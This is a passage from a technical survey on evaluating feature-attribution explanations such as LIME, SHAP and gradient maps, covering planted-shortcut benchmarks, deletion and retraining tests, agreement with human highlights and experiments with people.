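| Lost weights | Randomized the weights of VGG-16 from the top layer down | Guided backpropagation and similar methods hardly changed, as in the 2018 randomization tests |
| Unfamiliar input | Gave pictures of clothing to networks trained on digits, animals or ImageNet | The maps often looked similar to those from a network trained on clothing |

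The result for mislabelled pictures is to be expected, because a network that has learned a wrong label for a picture of a dog may still use the dog's head to assign it. A map can therefore be faithful and reveal nothing about the mistake. The clothing pictures show why judging maps by eye is risky. Plain gradient maps from the networks for clothing and digits had a structural similarity (SSIM) of 0.70, but their pixel rankings were unrelated (rank correlation of about 0.001).

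The evidence that the methods succeed with backgrounds is weaker than it looks. The researchers compared each map with two versions of the correct answer. The first marked only the background, and the second weighted the first by the map the method produced for the background without the animal. VarGrad, a variant of SmoothGrad that measures how much the noisy gradient maps vary instead of averaging them, scored 0.075 against the first version and 0.98 against the second. LIME scored 0.59 and 0.88. A high score against the second version mainly shows that adding the animal barely changed the background part of the map.

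In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) raise the more basic objection that a network doesn't necessarily use a planted feature, even if that feature predicts the label. They trained a network on the same altered pictures and found that it could be accurate on the animals alone, on the backgrounds alone and on both together, so a correct map might highlight the bird as well as the sky. They make a similar criticism of an earlier benchmark, *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang, 2019), which had found some methods more prone to false positives than others.

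### Forcing the network to use a known region

Zhou and colleagues (including Ribeiro, one of LIME's inventors) solved this by relabeling photographs of two similar bird species by coin toss, so that nothing in the original pictures predicted the new labels. They then altered only the photographs with a positive label, for example by adding a watermark or blurring a region. Any network that does much better than 50% on new pictures must be using the alteration.

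They trained 100 networks in this way, and 70 of them reached more than 95% accuracy. For those networks, they measured the share of the total attribution inside the region $R$ where the alteration could appear:

$$\text{Attr}(R) = \frac{\sum_{i \in R} |s_i|}{\sum_i |s_i|}$$

where $s_i$ is the attribution of pixel $i$. The share should be close to 100%, but none of the five methods (plain gradients, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP) consistently came near it. SHAP did best, with an average of 69% for regions that covered 40% of the picture, where a random map would get 40%.

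A low share on this measure doesn't prove that a user would miss the watermark. Suppose a watermark covers 5% of the picture and its pixels are ten times as bright on the map as all the others. A user would notice it, yet its share of the map's total brightness is only 0.5/(0.5 + 0.95), or about 34%.

Other results are harder to excuse. The alteration's share of the attribution should have risen as training progressed and the networks relied on it more, but it rose consistently only for SHAP on watermarks. No method reliably found the less visible alterations, which are the ones a user would most need help finding. The methods also tended to show a watermark's presence better than its absence, although the network could recognize an unmarked picture only by the watermark's absence.

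Zhou and colleagues also made the original picture partly informative again, by keeping the original label with probability $r$ instead of tossing a coin. There is then no single correct share, so they derived a lower limit from the Shapley value, the formula behind SHAP. It credits each source of information with the accuracy that it adds, averaged over the orders in which the sources could arrive. Take a network with perfect accuracy. Alone, the altered region raises its accuracy from 0.5 to 1. If the original features come first, they raise accuracy to at most $r$, and the region adds at least $1 - r$. The average is at least $(1.5 - r)/2$, out of a total gain of 0.5, so the region's share should be at least

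$$\frac{(1.5 - r)/2}{0.5} = 1.5 - r$$

For example, with $r = 0.8$ the region should get at least 70%. Many of the maps fell below the minimum, and even SHAP showed the expected decline with $r$ only for watermarks.

### Whether planted shortcuts are too clean

The main objection to these experiments is that planted features are cleaner than natural ones. "#0" appears nowhere else in the language and predicts the label exactly, whereas real shortcuts often predict it imperfectly, overlap with legitimate evidence or have no specific location. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) warns that current evaluations might not transfer to real-world scenarios.

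The usual reply is that a method that misses an easy shortcut is unlikely to find a hard one. This is a good defence of the negative results but not of the positive ones. For example, LIME's near-perfect precision on single planted words is weak evidence that it would find a vague stylistic habit spread over a whole review.

Negative results also need careful interpretation, because a method that fails to find a perfect shortcut might do better on a weaker, natural one. A perfect shortcut makes the model almost certain of the label, so the probability saturates. This may be why integrated gradients did much worse on toxic comments when Bastings and colleagues switched from the logit to the probability.

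A method may also fail only for one combination of model and settings, as the gradient's results for BERT and the LSTM show. Zhou and colleagues therefore recommend a dry run, in which developers train a similar model that has to use a known feature and check that their chosen method highlights it before they explain the real model. This seems like the best use of planted shortcuts, since it tests the settings the developers will use. But a dry run tests only the kinds of shortcut they think to plant.

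### Confirming a suspicion and discovering a shortcut

A user who suspects a hospital tag can pick out scans that contain it and check whether the map highlights it. Otherwise, the user may look at scans without a tag, or may see a bright corner and not realize that it matters. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied both situations in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*.

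The researchers trained networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, and linked one class to a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. To confirm that a network relied on the tag, they added it to pictures that the network had assigned to other classes. They counted the network as reliant if more than 85% of those pictures switched to the linked class, and as normal if fewer than 10% switched, whichever of the three features was added.

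The next table shows how closely maps of pictures with a tag resembled an ideal map that marks only the tag, on the SSIM scale:

| Method | Hand X-rays, network uses tag | Hand X-rays, network ignores tag | Dogs, network uses tag | Dogs, network ignores tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
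| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The methods mark a visible tag whether or not the network uses it. For the dog photographs, the plain gradient map resembled the ideal map slightly more when the network ignored the tag. So a highlighted tag doesn't by itself confirm that the network uses it. Adding the tag to other pictures and counting how many labels change is a more direct test, and the one the researchers trusted. None of the methods reliably showed when the network relied on a blurred background, even when the researchers knew to look for it.

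To test whether the maps reveal unknown shortcuts, they compared maps of ordinary pictures, without the tag, from networks that relied on the tag and networks that didn't. High similarity would mean that the maps gave no warning of the shortcut. On the hand X-rays, the similarity was 0.75 for guided backpropagation but only 0.35 to 0.39 for the other three methods, which they class as weak. They conclude that the methods fail, but only the guided backpropagation result clearly supports this. The other methods' maps did differ between networks, but a user normally has only one network and nothing to compare its maps with.

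The researchers also asked 200 people to rate whether they would recommend using a network. Participants who saw SmoothGrad maps gave networks that relied on a shortcut a median rating of 3 out of 5, whether or not they knew about possible shortcuts.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, object to the similarity scores. In a toy example, maps of pure noise scored 0.965 against the correct answer, while perfect maps scored 1. They replaced the scores with a trained detector that guesses from a single map whether the network being explained relies on a shortcut. For each of three planted features (a square, a stripe and noise), they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that didn't, and kept 30 of each to test the detector. On pictures of simple shapes, the detector was right 72% to 83% of the time, against 50% for guessing. On pictures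 that lacked the planted feature but came from the class linked to it, the detector was right 84% to 90% of the time.

The maps therefore contain information about shortcuts that people often can't see, which is a reason to keep looking for better ways to read them. But the detector was trained on 140 networks whose reliance on that shortcut was already known. Someone looking for an unknown shortcut has no such collection, so this method can't yet be used to discover shortcuts.

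A map also can't mark something that isn't in the picture. In 2025, Bacha and George added a red patch to training pictures for a network that tells sheep from cows. The network then labelled a sheep without a patch as a cow. Grad-CAM couldn't highlight the patch because it wasn't in the picture, but their own method marks parts of training pictures and did highlight it. This is one example on an older convolutional network (ResNet-18), but the limitation applies to any method that only marks parts of the input, including LIME.

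The search for shortcuts can also be automated. In *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026), a language model reads training texts without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short test that a computer can run. Software keeps the patterns that are statistically linked to a label. A second language model then edits texts to remove a pattern while preserving the meaning. If the classifier's probability for the linked label falls significantly, the classifier relies on the pattern.

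The method was tested on BERT and RoBERTa classifiers that judge whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another. Their training data contains patterns such as a link between the word "never" and contradiction. The edits confirmed that BERT relied on nine of ten candidate patterns and RoBERTa on six, so finding a pattern in the data doesn't establish that a given model relies on it. On sentiment data, the method found no patterns that the classifiers relied on.

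This gives a user the direct test that Bilodeau and colleagues recommend, even if the user doesn't already suspect a particular bias. However, the biases it rediscovered, such as reliance on negation and on words shared by the two sentences, were already well documented. The language model's training data may have included descriptions of them, so it is less clear how well the model would detect a shortcut that nobody has described.

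## Deletion tests and comparisons with human highlights

Most classifiers have no planted shortcut, so researchers usually have to score an explanation without knowing the right answer. They mainly use two methods. In a deletion test, they remove the words or pixels that the explanation ranks highest and measure how far the classifier's score falls. In a comparison with human highlights, they check whether the explanation ranks highly the words that people marked as reasons for the label.

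### Deletion and insertion curves

*RISE* (2018) introduced the usual deletion and insertion tests for images. The deletion test removes pixels from the full picture, highest-ranked first, and tracks the probability of the class. The insertion test adds pixels to a blank picture in the same order and tracks the same probability. Each test's score is the area under the probability curve, from 0 to 1. A good ranking should have a small deletion area and a large insertion area.

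The earlier toy classifier outputs 0.9 if a text contains "superb" or "wonderful", and 0.1 otherwise. For the text "superb film, wonderful cast", ranking A is "superb", "wonderful", "film", "cast", and ranking B swaps the middle two words.

| Words deleted or inserted | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, ranking A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.40 |
| Deletion, ranking B | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.60 |
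| Insertion, either ranking | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.80 |

(The area is the sum of the five values, with the first and last halved, divided by four.) Deletion favours ranking A, which identifies both words that matter. Insertion doesn't distinguish between the rankings, because adding "superb" alone restores the score.

ERASER, a benchmark for text models that DeYoung and colleagues published in 2020, has a separate number for each of these questions. If $R$ is the set of top-ranked words in a text $x$, then

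$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x \setminus R), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(R)$$

where $x \setminus R$ is the text without those words and $f(R)$ is the score for those words alone. Comprehensiveness should be high and sufficiency should be low. For the top two words of ranking A, they are 0.8 and 0. For ranking B, both are 0, so its top two words are enough for the prediction, but the prediction survives without them.

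On real pictures, the two curves can rank methods in nearly opposite orders. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) gives these averages for ImageNet:

| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.50 | 0.044 |
| LIME | 0.34 | 0.051 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.34 | 0.033 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.27 | 0.029 |

(RISE is also the name of an explanation method that covers random parts of the picture and records the scores.) Integrated gradients is last on insertion and first on deletion. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) suggests this is because sharp maps do well on deletion, while spread-out maps do well on insertion by adding useful secondary information early. Deletion also begins near the real picture and insertion begins at a blank one, so the two curves test the classifier on different kinds of input.

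A random ranking is a useful control for these tests. In *Look at the Variance!* (2021), gradient times input had a lower insertion score than a random ranking on three of four ImageNet classifiers. Many comparisons leave this control out, so they can't show whether any method is better than random. Scores from different studies also may not be comparable. According to *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023), most studies change every pixel, but some stop after 3.6%, 30% or 50%.

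### When the score falls because the input is odd

A picture with half its pixels greyed out is an out-of-distribution input, so the score may fall because the picture looks strange rather than because it has lost the evidence for its label. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large this effect can be in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each picture with the average colour, the accuracy of their ImageNet classifier, a ResNet-50, fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. But a new network trained on pictures altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining tenth of the pixels therefore still contained most of the information needed to classify the pictures, but the original network couldn't use it in that form.

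Deleting scattered specks leaves a very different picture from deleting one solid blob, so deletion tests can't be defended on the grounds that every method faces the same handicap. A better defence is that the classifier's score really does fall when those pixels are greyed out. The test is then faithful to the classifier's behaviour on damaged pictures, which may not be what the user wants explained.

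### Retraining after deletion

Hooker and colleagues address this with ROAR (remove and retrain). It computes a map for every training and test picture and replaces the highest-ranked fraction of pixels with the average colour. It then trains a new network from scratch on the altered pictures and measures its accuracy on the altered test set. The further accuracy falls, the better the ranking. The test takes a lot of computation, as they tested 18 variants of explanation methods on three large collections of photographs and trained five networks for every condition.

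Plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation were no better than a random ranking. Ordinary SmoothGrad was worse than a single map, despite the extra computation. Two variants, VarGrad and a version of SmoothGrad that squares each map before averaging, did far better than random. Squaring removes the signs, so a pixel whose derivative swings between large positive and large negative values ranks high instead of averaging close to zero.

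The main objection to ROAR is that it never tests the network being explained. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network is a different model, but argue that if its accuracy drops, the deleted pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. *GANMEX* (2020) instead treats the result as a measure of how well a method finds the key features of the dataset.

A simplified version of the researchers' own artificial example illustrates the difference. It has two features, $x_1 = z/10 + \eta$ and $x_2 = \eta$, where the sign of $z$ is the label and $\eta$ is noise. The model $10(x_1 - x_2)$ gives $z$. On its own, $x_2$ carries no information about the label, but deleting it leaves $z + 10\eta$, which is mostly noise. In the full example, four of 16 features carried the signal and all 16 shared the noise. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly even when the researchers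 deleted the 12 uninformative features first. With retraining, it held until they reached the other four. They count the quick fall as a failure of the ordinary deletion test. But a least-squares model trained on such data does use the uninformative features, to cancel the noise, so the fall correctly showed what that model depended on. ROAR showed that a retrained model could stay accurate without those features.

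A second objection, raised in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019), is that the retrained network can use the positions of the missing pixels as a cue. If a method marks the whole bird in every photograph of a bird, the deleted region is shaped like a bird, and the retrained network may recognize the shape. Accuracy then stays high, so the method gets a bad score even though its maps are sensible.

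The shape of the deleted region matters in another way. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, compared two ways of deleting pixels at random from photographs of birds, neither of which uses the classifier at all. One deleted scattered pixels and the other a single rectangle:

| Share deleted | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, scattered pixels | 76% | 73% | 71% | 68% | 62% |
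| Accuracy, one rectangle | 66% | 44% | 28% | 17% | 5% |

A network can guess a missing pixel from its neighbours but can't recover a missing head. Blurring a map clumps its top-ranked pixels together, so it should improve the ROAR score even though it can't add any information about the classifier. Song and colleagues found that blurring improved the score in 76 of 81 comparisons on ROAR and in 78 of 81 on ROAD, a later variant designed to reduce such problems.

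They also prove that a map can lose all its information about the model and still score better. In their example, the label equals the first of two random binary features, and the second is irrelevant. The explanation highlights the first feature in half of the cases and the second in the other half, depending on the model. If ROAR deletes the highlighted feature, the best possible accuracy is 75%. If every explanation instead highlights the first feature, whatever the model, accuracy falls to 50%, which is a better ROAR score.

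These results make the 2018 comparison with random rankings harder to interpret. Plain gradient maps are speckled, so deleting their top pixels leaves neighbouring pixels that can make up for the missing ones, and the maps may do badly for that reason alone. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports a similar difference between speckled and smooth maps on small photographs. For integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, accuracy didn't drop until 70% of the pixels were deleted, while Grad-CAM, which has smooth maps, was among the best methods. When the researchers smoothed their own method's maps, it did as well as Grad-CAM.

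### Methods that optimize the score

Despite these problems, insertion and deletion curves are still the standard test for image explanations. Ahmed and Syfullah (2026), in *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data*, use both curves and a weight-randomization test to support their claim that a sign-language classifier relies on the signing hand. If the classifier uses the hand, its score should fall when the hand is deleted, but the score would also fall if the classifier reacts badly to a large hole in the image.

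Some newer methods optimize these scores directly. Gu and colleagues divide a picture into 64 regions and build on a greedy search, which repeatedly adds the region that raises the class score the most. The search optimizes almost exactly what the insertion score measures, so a high insertion score is no longer independent evidence for the map. Their best variant for ResNet-101 raised the insertion score on correctly classified pictures from 0.841 to 0.848, but its deletion score worsened from 0.130 to 0.142. Developers can also train the classifier itself to get better insertion and deletion scores, as in *Explanation-based Training*. This may make the test fairer, because the classifier has then seen partly deleted pictures, but the score then partly measures the training.

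### The same problem in LIME's copies

The out-of-distribution problem affects LIME even before evaluation, because LIME computes its coefficients from the classifier's scores on texts with deleted words. Suppose a text has 20 distinct words, and deleting any of them lowers the classifier's probability for the label by the same amount, from 0.9 for the full text to 0.1 for an empty one, only because the text is more broken. LIME then gives each word a coefficient of 0.8/20 = 0.04, although none of them is evidence for the label. An equal penalty doesn't change the ranking, but in practice deleting a verb may damage a sentence more than deleting "the", and the verb would then rise in the ranking for reasons unrelated to its meaning.

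A deletion test is unlikely to detect this, since it also deletes words and measures how the score changes. If the test removes words in the same way as LIME, LIME does well on the test by describing how the classifier treats fragments.

Even a completely masked input may not be neutral. Berman, Merritt and colleagues (2026), in *What You Read is What You Classify*, found that a transformer that classifies DNA sequences didn't give all classes roughly equal scores when the sequence was empty or fully masked. They traced this to the network's design, which averages over all tokens, and had to mask the network's output as well as its input.

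### Words that people marked

Comparing explanations with human highlights doesn't require damaged inputs. Annotators mark the words that justify the correct label, and researchers check how highly an explanation ranks them. One common measure is average precision. For each marked word, it takes the share of marked words among all the words ranked at least that high, then averages these shares. If the only two marked words rank first and fourth, the result is (1/1 + 2/4)/2 = 0.75.

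Comparing an explanation with human highlights measures its plausibility, not its faithfulness. A faithful explanation of Ribeiro and colleagues' newsgroup classifier would highlight "Posting" and score poorly, because nobody would mark that word as a reason for "atheism". The comparison is therefore least reliable when the model has learned a shortcut, which is when an explanation would be most useful.

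Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, used both kinds of test on three types of network. The texts were pairs of sentences (does one follow from the other?), long film reviews and tweets. For the deletion test, they masked the top-ranked words in steps of 10% and computed the area under the curve of the classifier's performance, where lower is better. The results for BERT were:

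| Ranking | Human agreement: pairs | Reviews | Tweets | Deletion area: pairs | Reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.57 | 56 | 49 | 56 |
| LIME | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.75 | 48 | 59 | 42 |
| Plain gradient (length) | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.73 | 38 | 49 | 39 |
| Gradient times input (length) | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.77 | 37 | 50 | 37 |
| Gradient times input (mean) | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.62 | 57 | 64 | 56 |

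On short texts, LIME was better than a random ranking but behind the gradient methods, with one exception for tweets. On film reviews, no method clearly beat random deletion, and LIME did worse than random, though its result varied a lot between training runs (standard deviation 14). The reviews averaged 835 tokens and BERT accepts at most 512, so the ends of many reviews were cut off. The last two rows show the same gap between length and mean as the planted-word experiments.

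The researchers also averaged five measures: human agreement, deletion, how well an explanation predicts the classifier's confidence, and how consistent it is across models and across texts. On this average, LIME came first for BERT on sentence pairs, even though the gradient methods beat it on human agreement and deletion. The researchers favour gradient methods overall, but a user's choice should depend on which of the five properties matters for the task.

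One control in the study shows that agreement with human highlights may prove little. For a trained LSTM on sentence pairs, the plain gradient had an average precision of 0.50, compared with 0.41 for an LSTM with random weights and 0.30 for a random ranking. More than half of the gradient's advantage over a random ranking was therefore present before training. Atanasova and colleagues also found that when a network's explanations did well on deletion tests, they didn't necessarily match human highlights well, and the study treats the two as separate properties.

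### Filling the gaps with a language model

Several variants of LIME are designed to keep the copies fluent. XSPELLS and XPROA generate realistic texts with neural networks, while LLiMe uses a large language model to paraphrase the original. Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *LIME-LLM*, object that a paraphrase changes many things at once, so fitting a linear model can't show which change mattered. In their method, a language model fills in the masked words and leaves the rest unchanged. In half of the copies it uses words that preserve the predicted label, and in the other half words that push towards a different one. The method makes 20 copies, weights them by their similarity to the original and fits a linear model as usual.

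This solves the grammar problem but changes what the coefficients mean, because the language model's fills in effect become the baseline. Deleting "terrible" from "a terrible film" leaves "a film", whereas a label-preserving fill might produce "a dreadful film" and a label-changing fill "a great film". The first fill makes "terrible" look unimportant, and the second adds the effect of "great" to the effect of losing "terrible". Also, with only 20 copies, a text with more than 20 distinct words has more coefficients than data points, so the fit depends partly on the penalty.

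Mihaila and colleagues tested the method on BERT classifiers with 150 texts, 50 from each of three datasets: film review sentences (SST-2), hateful or offensive posts (HateXplain) and ungrammatical sentences (CoLA). They used ROC-AUC to measure agreement with the marked words. This is the chance that a randomly chosen marked word ranks above a randomly chosen unmarked one, and it is 0.5 for a random ranking.

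| Method | SST-2 | HateXplain | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| SHAP | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| LLiMe | 0.439 | 0.480 | 0.391 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

The researchers report a gain of up to 135% over LIME. That figure is for CoLA, where plain LIME scored 0.255, far below the chance level of about 0.5. They explain that broken sentences provide no signal for judging grammar, but a method with no signal should score near chance. LIME instead ranked the marked words systematically low, and reversing its ranking would give 0.745, the best result in the column.

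One possible cause is that LIME explained the wrong class. The package explains class 1 by default, which in the usual numbering is "acceptable" in CoLA, "normal" in HateXplain and "positive" in SST-2. The test used only unacceptable texts from CoLA, no normal posts from HateXplain, and equal numbers of positive and negative texts from SST-2. Explaining class 1 throughout would reverse the signs for every CoLA text and half of the SST-2 texts, and would tend to push HateXplain below chance too. The scores fit this pattern closely. Mihaila and colleagues don't report which class they used, so this is only a guess, but the gains over LIME shouldn't be given much weight until somebody checks.

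The kernel width is also puzzling, because the researchers describe 0.75 as LIME's default, but the package's default for text is 25. For tabular data, the default is 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns. If the researchers did pass 0.75 to the text explainer, a copy missing one of 20 words would get a weight of only about 0.003.

The comparison with integrated gradients doesn't have these problems, but the lead on SST-2 is just 0.016 on 50 texts. The lead also depends on which language model fills the gaps. The main results use Claude Sonnet 4.5. With GPT-4.1, the score drops to 0.578 on SST-2, well below integrated gradients, and to 0.550 on HateXplain, also below. On a second measure, which gives more weight to the top of the ranking, integrated gradients was ahead on both datasets even with Claude.

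The main text describes the marked words as human annotations, but according to the appendix, a language model marked the words for SST-2 and CoLA and two people then verified them. The team had chosen an earlier Claude model for the marking. An explanation built from one Claude model's word choices may agree with another's highlights partly because the two models tend to pick similar words, regardless of which words the BERT classifier uses. Mihaila and colleagues call their results evidence of fidelity, but they ran no deletion test and planted no shortcuts, so the results show only how plausible the explanations are.

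## Experiments with people

Deletion tests and comparisons with marked words score an explanation without anyone using it. Researchers have also given explanations to people and measured how well those people judge a model, predict its output, catch its errors or make decisions with its help.

### Judging a model

Ribeiro and colleagues ran three studies of LIME with people. In the first, crowd workers with a basic knowledge of religion but no expertise in machine learning chose between two versions of the classifier for posts about Christianity and atheism. The researchers had trained one version on the original posts, including header words such as "Posting", and the other on posts from which they had removed many of the words that don't generalize.

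| | Original classifier | Cleaned classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on held-out newsgroup posts | 94.0% | 88.6% |
| Accuracy on web pages from elsewhere | 57.3% | 69.0% |

Anyone who went by test accuracy would pick the original classifier, which does worse outside the newsgroups. The workers instead saw both classifiers' explanations side by side for six posts, with at most six words in each explanation, and picked the classifier they expected to do better in the real world. There were four groups of 100 workers. Two groups saw LIME's explanations, and two saw explanations from the one-word-at-a-time procedure used in the simulations. Within each pair, one group saw posts chosen by submodular pick and the other saw random posts. All four groups were good at finding the better classifier, and the group with LIME and submodular pick did best.

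No group saw the posts and predictions without explanations, so we can't tell from the study how much the explanations helped. Ribeiro and colleagues point to an earlier experiment by Groce and colleagues, in which people didn't notice the problems in the newsgroup data even after looking at many of a classifier's mistakes. This suggests that people wouldn't have noticed the problems from the raw posts alone, but a control group in the same study would have tested this directly.

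In the second study, workers tried to repair the original classifier. Ten workers each saw ten posts with ten-word explanations and marked the words that the classifier should not use. The researchers removed those words and retrained, which produced ten new classifiers, one per worker. Five more workers then did the same for each new classifier, which produced 50, and a third round produced 250. Accuracy on the outside web pages rose, although the workers didn't know those pages existed, and it rose more with submodular pick than with random posts. The three rounds behind each final classifier took just under 11 minutes of work in total and, with submodular pick, removed about 200 words. The workers largely agreed on which words to remove, and 174 of the 200 were each marked by at least half of them.

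This is the most convincing of the three studies because it measures accuracy on new data rather than opinions. However, it lacks a comparison with workers given only a list of the words most strongly linked to each label in the training data. Those workers might have done as well without any explanation method.

### Huskies and wolves

In the third and best-known study, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier on 20 photographs that they had selected so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom.

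They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. Eight predictions were correct. The two errors were a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same ten photographs with LIME's explanations and answered the same questions again:

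| | Before the explanations | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change in mentions of snow is unlikely to be a coincidence. If the students who changed their answers had been equally likely to change in either direction, a shift this big would happen less than 0.3% of the time. The fall in trust is less certain, because the same calculation gives 2% to 9%, depending on how many students gained trust, which the counts don't show.

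But the design can't show that the explanations caused the change. The same students answered twice, and no control group looked at the photographs again without explanations. A second look might have been enough for some of them to spot the snow, particularly since both errors involved it. Being asked the same question again may also suggest that the first answer missed something.

Another problem is that the researchers tested only a deliberately bad classifier, so any loss of trust counted as a success. A student who became suspicious of every classifier after seeing a patchy explanation would have looked as insightful as one who understood the flaw. Showing a sound classifier too would have separated the two kinds of student, because trust in that one should not have fallen.

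Snow is also an easy shortcut to find, since it fills large patches and everyone can name it, and 12 students had guessed it without help. Ratings collected by Adebayo's and Bhusal's teams showed that explanations don't always make people wary of a flawed or less accurate classifier.

### Predicting a text classifier's output

A model is simulatable if a person can predict its output for new inputs. Unlike a question about trust, a test of simulatability has a right answer. Nguyen (2018), in *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification*, asked crowd workers to guess the output of a small neural network for film reviews and newsgroup posts. The workers saw each text with its 10 or 20 top-ranked words highlighted. A comparison condition highlighted random words. About 850 workers made 15,300 guesses:

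| Highlighted words | Correct guesses, film reviews | Correct guesses, newsgroup posts |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 52% | 62% |
| LIME, 500 copies | 80% | 74% |
| LIME, 5,000 copies | 85% | 76% |
| Largest effect when deleted alone | 87% | 74% |
| Largest gradient | 85% | 79% |

These gains are large, but random highlights are a poor substitute for no highlights. The network had correctly labelled about 62% of the film reviews in the experiment, so a worker who ignored the highlights and always recognized the reviewer's real opinion would have scored about 62%. Workers with random highlights scored ten percentage points lower. The random words may have misled them, which would exaggerate the benefit of the real explanations.

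Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, make a more basic objection to this kind of test. The workers saw the explanation of the same prediction they had to guess. If the software highlights "funniest" and "hilarious", the output is almost certainly "positive", so the explanation reveals the label without teaching the worker anything about how the network would treat the next review.

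Hase and Bansal therefore ran two tests in which the explanations did not reveal the answer. The tests used film review sentences and records of people's income, and the participants were 32 undergraduates who had studied some computer science or statistics.

1. In the forward test, students studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and predicted its outputs for new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again.
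2. In the counterfactual test, students saw an input and the model's output, and predicted the output for an edited version of the input. They did this first without an explanation of the original prediction and then with one.

Half of the model's predictions were wrong, so students couldn't do well by guessing the true label. Over both tests, LIME raised the students' accuracy on the income records by 11.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval: 2 to 20), from an average of about 71%. On text, it raised their accuracy by 1.0 point (−9 to 11), from about 63%. The study found no clear benefit for text, but it was too small to rule out a useful one.

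The result for income records also needs to be replicated. Hase and Bansal ran ten tests, covering five explanation methods on two kinds of data. If none of the methods worked and the tests were independent, at least one would still give a result this strong about 13% of the time. Students always did the round without explanations first, so practice may have contributed to the gain. But practice can't explain the lack of a gain on text, because it should have raised accuracy there too.

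One sentence shows how LIME can fail at this task. The model rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. The edited version replaced "bittersweet" with "teary", "rich" with "vibrant" and "human" with "devoid", and the model rated it as negative. LIME's explanation of the original had included all three replaced words, but with weights below 0.04, so students had little reason to expect a different label. The explanation also gave them no information about "devoid", because LIME only removes words from the original text.

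The students nevertheless rated LIME's explanations of text 4.8 out of 7 for showing the model's reasons, the highest score of the five methods. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that students predicted the model's output better with explanations they rated higher, so opinion surveys are a doubtful way to choose an explanation method.

### Do deletion scores predict what helps people?

Nguyen compared the share of workers who guessed correctly with two deletion scores for the same explanation. One was the share of words that had to be deleted before the label changed, and the other was the average fall in the class's probability over the first ten deletions. The strongest of the 16 correlations was 0.37, though Nguyen describes them as moderate. For correctly labelled newsgroup posts in one of the two classes, both correlations had the wrong sign.

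A post from the atheism newsgroup shows why a faithful explanation may not help people. The network confidently assigned the post to Christianity, and the explanation highlighted words such as "thank", "mail", "discussions" and "seminary". Removing only a few of these words changed the label, so the explanation did well on the deletion test. The words were all more common in the Christianity newsgroup, but the workers had no way to know that, and they wrongly guessed "atheism". The explanation didn't help them because the network had learned accidental patterns in the data that mean nothing to an outsider.

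The quality of the highlights matters when the words make sense to people. In another experiment on film reviews, Nguyen took the ten words with the largest gradients and replaced some of them with random words. Across all the reviews, correct guesses fell from 86% with no replacements to 76% with four and 65% with eight. A deletion score can therefore detect an explanation that is mostly noise, but it is much less useful for choosing between two reasonable explanations.

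For images too, automatic scores have been poor predictors of how much an explanation helps people. *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) compared people's accuracy with three measures of how well a map matches a box drawn around the object. No correlation was above 0.22, and most were close to zero. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) found that none of the faithfulness scores it tested predicted whether a map would help. The map's complexity was a better predictor of when it would fail.

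### Predicting an image classifier's output

Colin and colleagues repeated the husky and wolf experiment with the controls that the original lacked. Participants studied example pictures with the network's labels and saliency maps, then predicted its labels for new pictures shown without maps. Each group of about 30 people saw only one kind of map, except for a comparison group that saw none. Another comparison group saw maps that mark whatever stands out visually in a picture, made without using the network.

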